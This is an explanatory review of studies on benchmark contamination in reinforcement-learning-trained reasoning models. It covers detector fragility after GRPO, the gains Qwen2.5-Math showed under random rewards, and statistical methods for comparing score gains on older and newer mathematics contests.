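Many contamination detectors rely on the fact that models tend to give higher probability to text they have trained on. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detection methods on models they had deliberately contaminated. They trained the model on a random half of the questions from each of six benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and the detectors had to distinguish that half from the other. The study scores detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen seen question above a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect detection gives 100%.

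In the first set of experiments, the researchers included the leaked questions in SFT, with solutions from a stronger model, and then trained the model further with GRPO on clean problems. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, half of the detectors performed close to chance even before GRPO, including one that checks whether a model can complete a truncated problem. The best detector, LiRA, which assumes some access to the distribution of the training data, averaged 89.13% before GRPO and 80.14% afterwards. Three simpler detectors, which use only the model's own probabilities, fell from an average of 73.4% to 58.3%, and were close to chance after a longer run of 156 steps.

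After GRPO, the model still benefited from the leaked questions, scoring 5.0 points higher across the six benchmarks than a model that had clean SFT and the same GRPO. But the probability gap between seen and unseen questions narrowed as the model became more confident overall. The researchers attribute most of this to clipping, which limits how far one GRPO update can move the model. When they removed clipping, one detector's score fell by 2.2 points instead of 14.2. Clipping is standard in GRPO and many related methods, so ordinary training can unintentionally weaken the evidence of a leak.

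In the second set of experiments, the leaked questions entered during a final round of SFT on models that could already reason at length. Almost all the detectors performed close to guessing, and LiRA averaged only 58.74%. The models' confidence had risen about as much on similar unseen questions as on the leaked ones, so there was little difference for the detectors to pick up.

A detector that finds nothing in a model trained with reinforcement learning therefore provides little evidence that the model is uncontaminated. Detectors are more likely to work on checkpoints saved before the reinforcement learning, and the researchers ask developers to release more of them. Few developers do, which is another reason to rely on a contest held after the model's release.

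Other researchers are building detectors specifically for reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that older methods struggle with test questions a model sees at this stage because reinforcement learning rewards any successful answer, so there may be no fixed text for a detector to recognise. It proposes a detection method called Self-Critique and a test set for comparing detectors. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, instead examine the model's internal activity layer by layer. They found that contaminated models react differently to small changes in the input, and their method outperformed detectors that use only outputs. Outperforming the older detectors is a modest achievement if they are close to guessing, and the method requires access to the model's weights.

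### Whether reinforcement learning revives memorised answers

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, used matched pairs of models to test whether post-training brings back answers a model was trained on during pre-training. They continued the pre-training of two Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) and two Gemma3 models (1 and 4 billion) on 25 billion tokens. One model in each pair also received five copies of the test questions from MBPP and from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. All the copies appeared in the first 2 billion tokens, so more than 23 billion clean tokens followed.

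The contaminated models' advantage rose sharply when they were trained on the test questions, then shrank almost to nothing. It returned when the researchers trained both models in each pair on the benchmarks' separate training problems, using either SFT or GRPO. The advantage then exceeded 2 points in every case except the smallest Qwen model after SFT on GSM8K, and was at most 4 points. SFT usually restored more of the advantage than GRPO did.

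SFT and GRPO differed more clearly on tests that had not leaked. After SFT, the contaminated models had almost no extra advantage on GSMPlus, which consists of altered GSM8K problems, or on HumanEval, another programming test. After GRPO they had a smaller but positive advantage on these tests too. Kocyigit and Yildirim compared the two effects by subtraction:

difference = (contaminated model's advantage on GSM8K) − (its advantage on GSMPlus)

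After SFT, this difference grew with model size. After GRPO, it shrank and even became negative, so the larger models benefited at least as much on the altered problems as on the leaked ones. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that GRPO turned some of the leaked material into more general ability. They suspect the leaked material helped because it was high-quality and used exactly the same prompt format as the test.

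GSMPlus is not an ideal test of that conclusion, because its problems are near copies of the leaked ones. A model that has learned to solve the original has an advantage on the altered version. HumanEval is more independent, but the coding results cover only the larger models. The error bars also leave out variation between training runs, which matters when the effects are only 2 to 4 points. GSM8K dates from 2021, so the supposedly clean models may have seen its questions before the experiment began, which would make the measured effect of the leak too small.

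The study still supports the idea that post-training can bring back an advantage from leaked test material. Each pair had nearly equal scores before GRPO, so almost all of the later advantage would count as a gain from reinforcement learning. But an advantage of a few points cannot explain gains as large as R1-Zero's 62-point gain on AIME 2024, at least if the effect is similar in much larger models. The effect is also not specific to reinforcement learning, since SFT usually brought back more of the advantage.

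The detector experiments by Wang and colleagues gave a different result. The table shows average scores across their six benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model and SFT data | After SFT | After GRPO on clean problems | Gain from GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, clean | 38.41 | 40.53 | +2.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with leaked questions | 47.23 | 45.55 | −1.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, clean | 33.25 | 35.37 | +2.12 |
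| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with leaked questions | 40.68 | 41.68 | +1.00 |

Here the leak made the gain from GRPO look smaller, probably because the models had been trained on the leaked questions during SFT, just before GRPO, so their scores were already inflated and GRPO had little forgotten material to recover. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, training on billions of clean tokens had weakened the leak's effect before reinforcement learning began. Wang and colleagues also added leaked questions to the GRPO problems themselves, after clean SFT, and found no significant difference from clean GRPO. However, their runs were short, and a longer run would give the model more practice on the same questions.

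Contamination can therefore bias a measured gain in either direction, depending on when the test material entered training and how much training followed. A low starting score, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's on AIME 2024, is also weak evidence that the starting model wasn't trained on the test, because Kocyigit and Yildirim's contaminated models showed almost no advantage until after post-training.

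## Why random rewards raised Qwen2.5's scores on old mathematics tests

Kocyigit and Yildirim introduced leaks deliberately, and later training revived their effect. In June 2025, a similar effect seemed to appear without deliberate leaks in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a very common starting model in RLVR research. Its scores on old mathematics tests rose by as much as 21 points after training with random rewards, which don't depend on whether an answer is right. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and some of the best evidence comes from testing the same model on problems published after its release.

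### Gains from meaningless rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained the model with GRPO for 300 steps on the DeepScaleR set of mathematics problems, and varied only the rule for giving a reward of 1. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's MATH-500 score by 29.1 points from 49.4%. Random rewards, which gave every answer a 50% chance of earning 1 regardless of its content, raised it by 21.4 points. To reward wrong answers, the researchers labelled each problem with the model's own most common answer, kept the problems where that label was wrong, and rewarded answers that matched it. This raised the score by 24.1 points. Rewarding any answer that put its final result in a box, as the prompt asked, raised it by 13.8 points.

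Under random and wrong-answer rewards, the scores of Llama3 models and of OLMo2, a model family with open training data, mostly stayed flat or fell. Qwen's gains therefore depended on something in its earlier training.

A coin toss rewards half of the model's right answers. GRPO makes those more likely and the unrewarded half less likely, and on average the two effects cancel. The gain from random rewards therefore can't be explained by the fact that most of the model's answers, and so most of the rewarded ones, are right.

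Some of the gain came from a low starting score. Shao and colleagues found that the untrained model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 with its default prompt and 68.8% when they replaced that prompt with a paragraph of Latin filler text. It scored 72.2% when Wu and colleagues removed the chat template and always took the most likely next token. Training with random rewards raised the score to about 71%, roughly what a change of prompt would have achieved. Training with correct rewards raised it to 78.5%.

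### Reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues proposed that RLVR brings out useful habits the model learned in pre-training, even when the rewards are meaningless. Their main example is "code reasoning". Before RLVR, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, against 28.0% of the answers without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Across the rewards tested, 58.3% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from plain language to code.

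Shao and colleagues also tested the coding habit directly by making the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15.0 points. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points, so using code helps some models and harms others. They then withheld rewards from any answer that contained Python. The format reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong-answer reward raised its MATH-500 score as much as before, so code can't be the whole explanation. A reward for avoiding repetition also helped the model, and the researchers presented code as one habit among several.

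This explanation does not require the model to have memorised any test answers. Shao and colleagues noted that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by recalling memorised answers. But it stopped using code when they retold the problems with a different story. They suspected that it had seen many solutions that used code during pre-training. If those included solutions to the test problems, it would be hard to tell whether the model was relying on a habit of using code or on memory of those solutions.

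### The gains on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025

AIME 2025 took place after the release of every model in the study. On AIME 2024, correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.3 points, and random and wrong-answer rewards each raised it by 10.2. On AIME 2025, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the others changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The age of the DeepScaleR problems matters little for the random-reward result, because random rewards would not have revealed an answer even if those problems had included one from the contest.

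Shao and colleagues suggested that AIME 2025 was further from what Qwen had learned in pre-training, so meaningless rewards had less knowledge to bring out. This could be because Qwen had memorised answers to the older problems, or because its habits happen to suit those problems better. The test is also so small that 4.5 points is little more than one problem, and the researchers warned that differences below about 2 points may mean nothing.

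The same pattern appears without any training. Wu and colleagues measured the untrained model with and without its chat template, averaging over 16 answers per problem. The table shows those scores beside the gains Shao and colleagues measured. The two groups used different settings, so only the broad pattern is comparable.

| Test | Template removed, no training | Gain from random rewards | Gain from correct rewards |
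|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 48.8% → 68.5% (+19.7) | +21.4 | +29.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 11.5% → 18.3% (+6.9) | +10.2 | +15.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.5% → 6.9% (+3.3) | Between −0.4 and +4.5 | Clearly larger than from the other rewards |

Removing the template raised scores about twice as much on AIME 2024 as on AIME 2025. So a large part of the random-reward gain may come from the model overcoming an awkward prompt, which raises the score more on tests where the model can produce more correct answers. This doesn't explain why it can produce more of them for the older contest.

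### Completing problems from their opening words

In July 2025 Wu and colleagues argued that random rewards raised Qwen2.5's scores because the model had memorised problems from the old tests. Part of their evidence was the truncated-problem test described earlier. Given the opening words of a question about 2^24, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, while Llama3.1-8B wrote a different one, about numbers of divisors below 50, and added five answer options.

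The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six tests. The first column of figures shows how often the model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly when given 60% of its text. The other two show how often it answered correctly when given the full text and when given only the first 40%, averaged over 16 attempts without the template. The AMC set has 83 problems, and Minerva Math is an older set of 272.

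| Test | Exact completions from 60% of the text | Right answers, full text | Right answers, 40% of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 68.5% | 31.0% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 49.5% | 37.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 18.3% | 14.2% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 11.4% | 1.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 9.5% | 3.1% |

Apart from the few MATH-500 problems mentioned earlier, Llama3.1-8B completed none exactly.

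The AIME figures are the most informative. Hiding 60% of each problem lowered the model's score on AIME 2024 by only about 4 points but reduced its score on AIME 2025 to zero. If the model answered the truncated 2024 problems from memory, skill accounts for only about 4 points of its full 2024 score, which is no more than it scored on the full AIME 2025 problems. This estimate is rough because the model might also have been able to solve some of the problems it remembered, but memory could account for the whole difference between its scores on the two contests.

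Qwen2.5-Math-7B is better at mathematics than Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. It averaged 6.9% on AIME 2025 and 9.5% on LiveMathBench, against Llama's 0.4% and 3.3%. Wu and colleagues also report 16.7% for Qwen on AIME 2025, but that comes from a single run in which it got five problems right. Comparing the two families therefore can't isolate the effect of contamination, because they differ in skill as well as in what they have memorised.

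The truncated-problem test can also miss memorised material. Given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of MATH-500 and a third of AIME 2024. The post-trained version, Qwen3-14B, completed 7.4% of MATH-500 and none of AIME 2024. Post-training presumably made the model less likely to continue a question instead of answering it. The test is therefore more informative on a base model than on a post-trained one, like the detectors that lose accuracy after GRPO.

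The memory explanation fits Minerva Math less well. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) names Minerva Math and MATH-500 as the two tests on which meaningless rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score most, yet the model could complete the wording of almost none of the Minerva Math problems. It may have memorised the answers without the exact wording, or the gain may have had another cause, such as learning to present answers in the required form.

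### Training on freshly generated arithmetic

Wu and colleagues then set up an experiment to test whether Qwen had memorised the tests or was so good at mathematics that even meaningless rewards could improve it. If mathematical ability was the cause, they argued, random rewards should also work on problems the model could not have seen.

They wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that builds arithmetic expressions from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of those numbers. An expression can take from one to 20 steps to evaluate. Many of the answers are long decimals, which the model almost never matches exactly, so a reward of 1 or 0 would give it hardly anything to learn from. The researchers used a graded reward instead. For a model's answer a and a correct answer b:

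r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

The constant ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 200 and the model answers 200.4, it loses 0.2 for absolute error and 0.001 for relative error, so its reward is about 0.8. If it answers 210, it loses the maximum of 0.5 for absolute error and 0.025 for relative error, so its reward is 0.475.

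The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and tested it on another 300, then did the same with ten-step problems. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily, and its average reward passed the best that the starting model had achieved in 16 attempts per problem. With random rewards, training was unstable. The model improved slightly on the five-step problems, which the researchers attributed to it learning the answer format, but these gains faded on the ten-step problems. Inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, made performance collapse. Even with correct rewards, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct never passed its own best result from 16 attempts.

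Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination, not the model's strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. Their RandomCalculation experiment is good evidence that correct rewards improve multi-step arithmetic with decimal answers and that random rewards don't. But besides removing contamination, it changed the training problems, the task and the scoring. A habit such as code reasoning may help less on this kind of arithmetic, since the model has to predict the output of its code without running it. The experiment also doesn't measure whether a gain from ordinary mathematics training carries over to new mathematics problems, because the model trained on RandomCalculation itself.

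*Spurious Rewards Paradox* used a cleaner design, keeping the training the same and changing only the test. It examined a model that Shao and colleagues had already trained on meaningless rewards. The model's accuracy on LiveMathBench had improved only marginally. It had become better at completing truncated versions of the problems it had newly learned to solve on MATH-500, but not on LiveMathBench. This is more direct evidence than RandomCalculation that the training made memorised material easier to retrieve. Accuracy improved on the same LiveMathBench questions under correct, wrong and random rewards, which suggests that correct rewards added little on that test, although it has only 100 questions and the model was small.

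### Whether clipping provides the signal

A random reward can push a model in a consistent direction, an effect that Shao and colleagues traced to GRPO's clipping. The model's habits and memory do not explain it.

GRPO samples a batch of answers and then makes several updates from it, eight in these experiments. For each token it tracks a ratio:

ρ = (token's probability under the updated model) / (its probability when the batch was sampled)

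With the usual limit of 0.2, GRPO stops raising a token's probability once ρ passes 1.2 and stops lowering it once ρ falls below 0.8. Under random rewards, the advantage is as likely to be positive as negative, so inside this band the upward and downward pushes cancel on average. Outside the band, clipping has removed the pushes in one direction:

- If ρ < 0.8, only upward pushes remain, so the average push is +μ.
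- If ρ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the average push is 0.
- If ρ > 1.2, only downward pushes remain, so the average push is −μ.

Here μ is half the average size of the advantage. In general, clipping pulls a token's probability back towards its old value, but it can only pull a very likely token upwards. If the old probability was 0.85, the upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the token is never pulled down. It is pulled up if its probability falls below 0.68. A token with an old probability of 0.02 can easily move outside its band of 0.016 to 0.024 in either direction, so it can be pulled both up and down. Over many batches, this difference should concentrate probability on whatever the model already tended to write.

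Shao and colleagues applied this to code reasoning, and Wu and colleagues applied the same mathematics to memorised answers. Wu and colleagues found that the model gave high probabilities to the digits of its MATH-500 answers both before and after training. On ten-step RandomCalculation problems, the probability was typically about 0.5. The band for a token with that probability runs from 0.4 to 0.6. They argued that the token's probability would seldom leave this band, so it would receive almost no net push.

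The argument has a gap, because likely tokens, like unlikely ones, get no net push within the clipping range. A token with probability 0.85 has to fall to 0.68 before clipping gives it a net upward push, so the mechanism does more to stop likely tokens from declining than to make them rise. Wu and colleagues' explanation also requires the model to learn an unlikely answer format before it can give the memorised answers, and clipping doesn't explain how random rewards would teach it that format.

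Experiments conflict on whether clipping explains the gains. Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways and found no reliable improvement from random rewards, although a few individual runs still ended with high scores. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the training with the same model and main settings and found that scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens at any point. They also calculated that the ordinary, unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation doesn't settle the question, because large random pushes can cancel over hundreds of steps while a small consistent one adds up. Their training runs are stronger evidence, and make clipping unlikely to be the sole cause. Shao and colleagues still put clipping first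 in the revised abstract they posted in February 2026, where they also write that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Whether stronger models gain more

Chen and colleagues proposed that random rewards help models that are already good at the task. Suppose n of the G answers to a problem are right. They calculated how much of the push towards right answers is lost, on average, when random rewards replace correct ones:

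expected loss = n × (G − n) / G

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if eight are right and 1.75 if 14 are right. A stronger model therefore loses less, and Chen and colleagues argued that it is more likely to improve. But the loss is also 1.75 when only two answers are right. And the loss always equals the push that correct rewards would have provided, so on average random rewards give right answers no push, however strong the model is. The formula helps explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less during this training, but not why they rise.

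Chen and colleagues did find the effect in a model other than Qwen2.5-Math. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on solutions from DeepSeek's R1, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training on random rewards without clipping, before the run became unstable and the score dropped. It also improved with clipping. Memorisation could still explain these gains, because Chen and colleagues report that both the underlying Llama model and R1 show contamination on MATH-500.

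They offered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as a counterexample, since it may also be contaminated but did not gain in the same way. At most, this shows that contamination alone is not enough to produce the effect. Shao and colleagues did see that model improve under random rewards, only more slowly, so the length of training may also matter. Chen and colleagues also note that Oertell and colleagues challenged the reported gains, attributing them to evaluation artefacts and algorithmic shortcuts, and found that random rewards sometimes made reasoning worse.

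### Models with open training data

Researchers can better test the memory explanation by using new problems and models whose training they can follow stage by stage. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved versions of OLMo-2-7B for 500 steps each, with either correct or random rewards. They used newly generated arithmetic word problems in the style of GSM8K, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

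At the end of the main pre-training stage, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards raised this by 79.5 points on average, and random rewards by only 4.3. The developers then began "mid-training", which uses a smaller, curated mixture with more task-focused text. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, the model started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised its score by 26.8 points on average. Most of that gain came from four of the eight runs, which finished between 59.0% and 77.5%.

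Leaked answers cannot explain this result. However, the average change under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points across 12 versions from mid-training, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. This inconsistency may help explain why Shao and colleagues saw little benefit for OLMo2 on MATH-500.

A second experiment suggests what the random rewards brought out. Mao and colleagues replaced every training question with random tokens, but kept an instruction to solve the mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the final number on a marked line. In the best of 32 runs, a mid-training version of OLMo-2 improved from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, no run scored above 23% at any evaluation. The training questions contained no mathematics in either case, so the model cannot have learned any from them. More likely, it became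 more consistent at working through a problem and giving the answer in the expected form. Mao and colleagues saw the same contrast in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and accept that the training may have done no more than improve how the models choose words.

They also trained both versions of OLMo-2, one from before mid-training and one from after it had started, on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later version gained an average of 4.5 points with one set of answers and 13.7 with the other, while the earlier version gained 0.6 and 2.9. Since the answers and rewards were the same, the difference has to come from what the model had already learned. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' explanation, which would require the difference to come from the quality of the rewarded answers.

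OLMo-3-7B showed a similar pattern. Correct rewards began to work before random ones did, and large gains from random rewards appeared later in mid-training than they had for OLMo-2. SmolLM2-1.7B, a smaller open model, improved with correct rewards but never gained much from random ones.

These results weaken the claim by Wu and colleagues that random rewards stop working on clean problems, but they do not overturn the evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised much of MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Both causes can operate together, since random rewards may make the model answer more consistently, which will raise its score more on a test for which it has memorised many of the answers.

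### Random rewards as a check for contamination

A random-reward run is a useful control, whatever causes its gains. A researcher trains the same starting model twice on the same problems, once with correct rewards and once with random ones, and compares the gains. On AIME 2024, random rewards produced two-thirds of the gain that Qwen2.5-Math-7B made with correct rewards (10.2 points out of 15.3). The model could improve by at least that much without any information about which answers were right, so that part of the gain isn't evidence that it learned from its successes. Subtracting one gain from the other gives only an approximate measure of what correct rewards add, because the two kinds of training change the model in different ways. Under correct rewards, for instance, code reasoning first increased and then declined as the model got better at solving problems in plain language.

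The control is weaker as a test for contamination. A gain from random rewards on an old test may reflect memorised answers, a useful habit or an unsuitable prompt. OLMo-2 gained on problems it could not have seen, so a gain alone does not prove that test data leaked. The absence of a gain does not rule out a leak either, given the mixed results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The control is more informative when the researcher also runs both trained models on a later benchmark. If random rewards raise scores on the old test but not on the new one, as largely happened with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the two AIMEs, memorisation becomes a more likely explanation, and a truncated-problem test on the base model can support it.

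*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the cause as unsettled because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Open models offer the best chance of settling it because researchers can search their training data for the test problems. Nobody outside Alibaba can do this for Qwen. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an RLVR set-up, RL-Zero, that its developers recommend for experiments because it needs much less computing power than a common alternative. Computing power matters because results vary so much from run to run that experiments need many runs. Mao and colleagues used between eight and 32 random-reward runs for each condition in their main experiments, and a single run took Shao and colleagues about 24 hours on eight A100 processors.

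## How to compare gains on old and new tests

A model that scores lower on a newer test than on an older one may have memorised the older test, or the newer test may be harder. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested dozens of open reasoning models under standard conditions. One of them, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 and 22.3% on AIME 2025. Twelve models that other groups had trained from it with reinforcement learning also scored lower on the 2025 contest. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret the drop in the trained models as a sign of overfitting. However, the starting model's score also fell, and they describe AIME 2025 as the more challenging contest, so the drop alone cannot show overfitting.

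### Subtracting one gain from the other

A better comparison uses gains, because the starting model takes the same harder test:

difference in gains = (trained score − starting score, earlier benchmark) − (trained score − starting score, later benchmark)

Statisticians call the gain on the old test minus the gain on the new one a difference in differences. DeepScaleR-1.5B, one of the twelve models, gained 8.3 points on AIME 2024 (from 28.7% to 37.0%) and 8.0 on AIME 2025 (from 22.3% to 30.3%). The gains differ by only 0.3 points, although the trained model scored 6.7 points lower on the newer contest.

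The subtraction removes anything that changes both models' scores on a test by the same number of points. It assumes that, without contamination or tuning, training would have added the same number of points on both tests. This is often doubtful, because training can't raise the score on problems the starting model always solves, and seldom raises it on problems that are far too hard for the model. Phi-4-reasoning gained 8.2 points more on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, probably in part because it had more room to improve on the newer contest.

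The result also depends on whether gains are measured in percentage points or in odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). In the Seirênes experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 10.2% to 22.8% on AIME 2024 and from 5.3% to 17.8% on AIME 2026. These gains are nearly equal in percentage points, at 12.6 and 12.5, but the odds of a right answer rose 2.6-fold on the older contest and 3.9-fold on the newer one. Neither scale is correct by default, so the evidence for a conclusion is weak if it holds on only one of them.

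A difference near zero does not show that the old scores are clean, because the comparison detects only contamination or tuning that changes the gain. If a model had memorised answers before reinforcement learning and gave them just as reliably afterwards, the leak would raise its old-test scores before and after training equally and cancel out. A leak can even make the difference negative, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, where leaked questions in the SFT data left less for GRPO to improve.

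Researchers can check the method on two tests newer than the model, where any difference in gains must come from something other than memory, such as difficulty or chance. AIME 2025 and AIME 2026 are both newer than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Seirênes gained 9.9 points on AIME 2025 and 12.5 on AIME 2026, a difference of −2.6. This check is only approximate, because the reinforcement-learning problems may have included some from AIME 2025.

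### Using human scores to adjust for difficulty

Balunovic and colleagues adjusted for difficulty with the scores of human contestants, on the assumption that people at the same rank are about equally able each year. They plotted each model's 2024 score against its 2025 score and added a line through the scores that contestants at the same rank achieved in the two years. A model's excess is its distance above this line:

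excess = model's 2024 score − 2024 score of the contestants whose rank matches the model's 2025 score

Suppose a model scores 50% on the 2025 contest, the same score as a contestant who beat 90% of the field. If a contestant at that rank scored 45% in 2024, the model should also score about 45% on the 2024 contest. If it scores 60%, it is 15 points above the expected score.

On AIME, many models scored 10 to 20 points above the line. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, scored about 40 points above it, which Balunovic and colleagues call extreme contamination. The excess was much smaller on HMMT. The researchers suggest that developers are less likely to have included HMMT in their training data because it is less prominent.

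The contrast with HMMT supports their interpretation, because a general change in how models compare with people would probably have appeared in both contests. However, HMMT is harder for models (QwQ-32B-Preview scored 33.3% on AIME 2025 and 18.3% on HMMT 2025), and a mismatch in difficulty might produce a smaller excess where scores are low.

The human adjustment assumes that contestants are about equally strong in both years, which may not hold if the qualifying marks for AIME change. It also assumes that when problems become harder for people, they become harder for models too. The models in MathArena had an average accuracy of 68.6% in number theory, 64.5% in algebra, 55.5% in geometry and 48.8% in combinatorics. Replacing three combinatorics problems with number theory problems on a 30-problem contest would therefore raise the average model's score by about 2 points, even if people found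 the two versions equally hard. A change in topics of this size can't explain an excess of 10 to 20 points, let alone 40.

Balunovic and colleagues adjusted scores, not gains, so the excess could have come from any stage of training or from tuning. To adjust a gain with the same line, a researcher would convert the starting and trained models' 2025 scores into their 2024 equivalents, subtract the starting model's score from the trained model's, and compare the result with the actual gain on the 2024 contest. This avoids assuming that training adds the same number of points to both tests, but it still relies on human difficulty as a guide to difficulty for models.

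### Other reasons for a larger gain on the old test

Part of a gain may come from a starting score that is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers with those in official releases and standardised tests, and found discrepancies that could affect the papers' main claims. They warn that training may mainly teach a model to work with the evaluation format. A low starting score can also distort the difference between gains on old and new tests. For example, removing the chat template raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by about 3.6 points more on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025. If a researcher used the template only for the starting model, the gain would appear larger on AIME 2024 by that amount even without any training.

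A limit on answer length can have a similar effect. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the limit from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens and found that short limits cut off unfinished answers, which lowered the model's score. The papers they reviewed used limits between 3,000 and 32,768 tokens. If harder problems need longer answers, a tight limit will hide more of the gain on the harder contest. Researchers can check for this by reporting how many answers reached the limit on each test.

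Tuning to the old test inflates the difference between gains on the old and new tests, even if no problems leaked. If a team chose a model version for its AIME 2024 score, rerunning it on that contest with fresh samples removes the luck in the original answers, but not the advantage of happening to suit those 30 problems.

The training problems may also resemble the old contest more closely than the new one in topic or style. In that case the model has learned something, but something narrower than its score on the old contest suggests. Near copies of the new contest's problems on the web raise scores on that contest and make the difference in gains look smaller. A larger gain on the old contest is therefore a reason to look for contamination, but other evidence, such as a truncated-problem test, is needed to show whether memory is the cause.

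### How much scores vary between runs

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same model gets different scores when it repeats a test. A number called the random seed determines these choices. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each with different seeds and reported that scores varied by 5 to 15 points. Scores varied most on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and AMC 2023, which has 40.

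The paper calls this spread a standard deviation, but the upper figure is too large to be one. If the answers to the 30 problems are independent, the standard deviation of one run cannot exceed 9.1 points. The paper's detailed results for three small models imply standard deviations of 5.2 to 6.3 points on AIME 2024. A single run is still very unreliable, since most of the gains that researchers compare are only a few times larger than this.

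Averaging over more runs reduces the variation. The table gives standard deviations for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, calculated from the variances that Hochlehnert and colleagues publish.

| Test | 1 run | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6.3 points | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.9 points | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| MATH-500 | 1.1 points | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Comparing gains on an old and a new test involves four scores, one for each model on each test, and the random variation in all four adds up. If the trained model's scores vary as much as the starting model's, the standard deviation of the difference in gains between the two AIMEs is about 11 points with one run of each test, 3.5 points with ten and 1.8 with 30. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise at least 30 runs on small tests, but used ten on AIME in their main comparison to save computing time.

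These test runs all use one finished model. Retraining from the same starting point would produce a somewhat different model, and repeated tests of one model can't measure that difference. A claim about a training method, rather than one set of weights, therefore needs several training runs.

### Settings and hardware

Sampling settings can change a score as much as training does. Temperature controls how often a model departs from its most likely next token. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied it from 0 to 1 and saw scores change by up to 15 points. They also varied top_p, which restricts the choice to the most likely tokens that together hold a set share of the probability, and saw scores change by up to 8 points. Higher temperatures gave better peak scores but made scores less stable.

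Researchers disagree about which settings are fair. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature and top_p for each model and using them for every test. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) instead uses the values that each model's publisher recommends, as MathArena does. Tuning the settings avoids penalising a model for a poor default, but tuning them on AIME 2024 gives the old test an advantage over the new one. Publishers may also have chosen their recommended values using AIME 2024. A researcher who tunes the settings can avoid this problem by tuning them on a third test.

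The choice of prompt also affects the measured gain. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions did worse without their usual template, while base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better without one. If the base and trained models get the same prompt, part of the gain may come from the trained model's familiarity with it. Using each model's best prompt removes that part, but also removes any real benefit from learning the format. Reporting the gain both ways shows how much of it depends on the prompt.

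Scores can also depend on the computer used for testing. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters, and AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for one small model and 6 points for a larger one. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 7.3% on their own cluster and 11.3% on a commercial one with the same type of processor and the same software package. Each average came from about ten runs, so chance could account for 2 or 3 points of this gap. Still, testing the starting and trained models on different systems adds an avoidable source of error.

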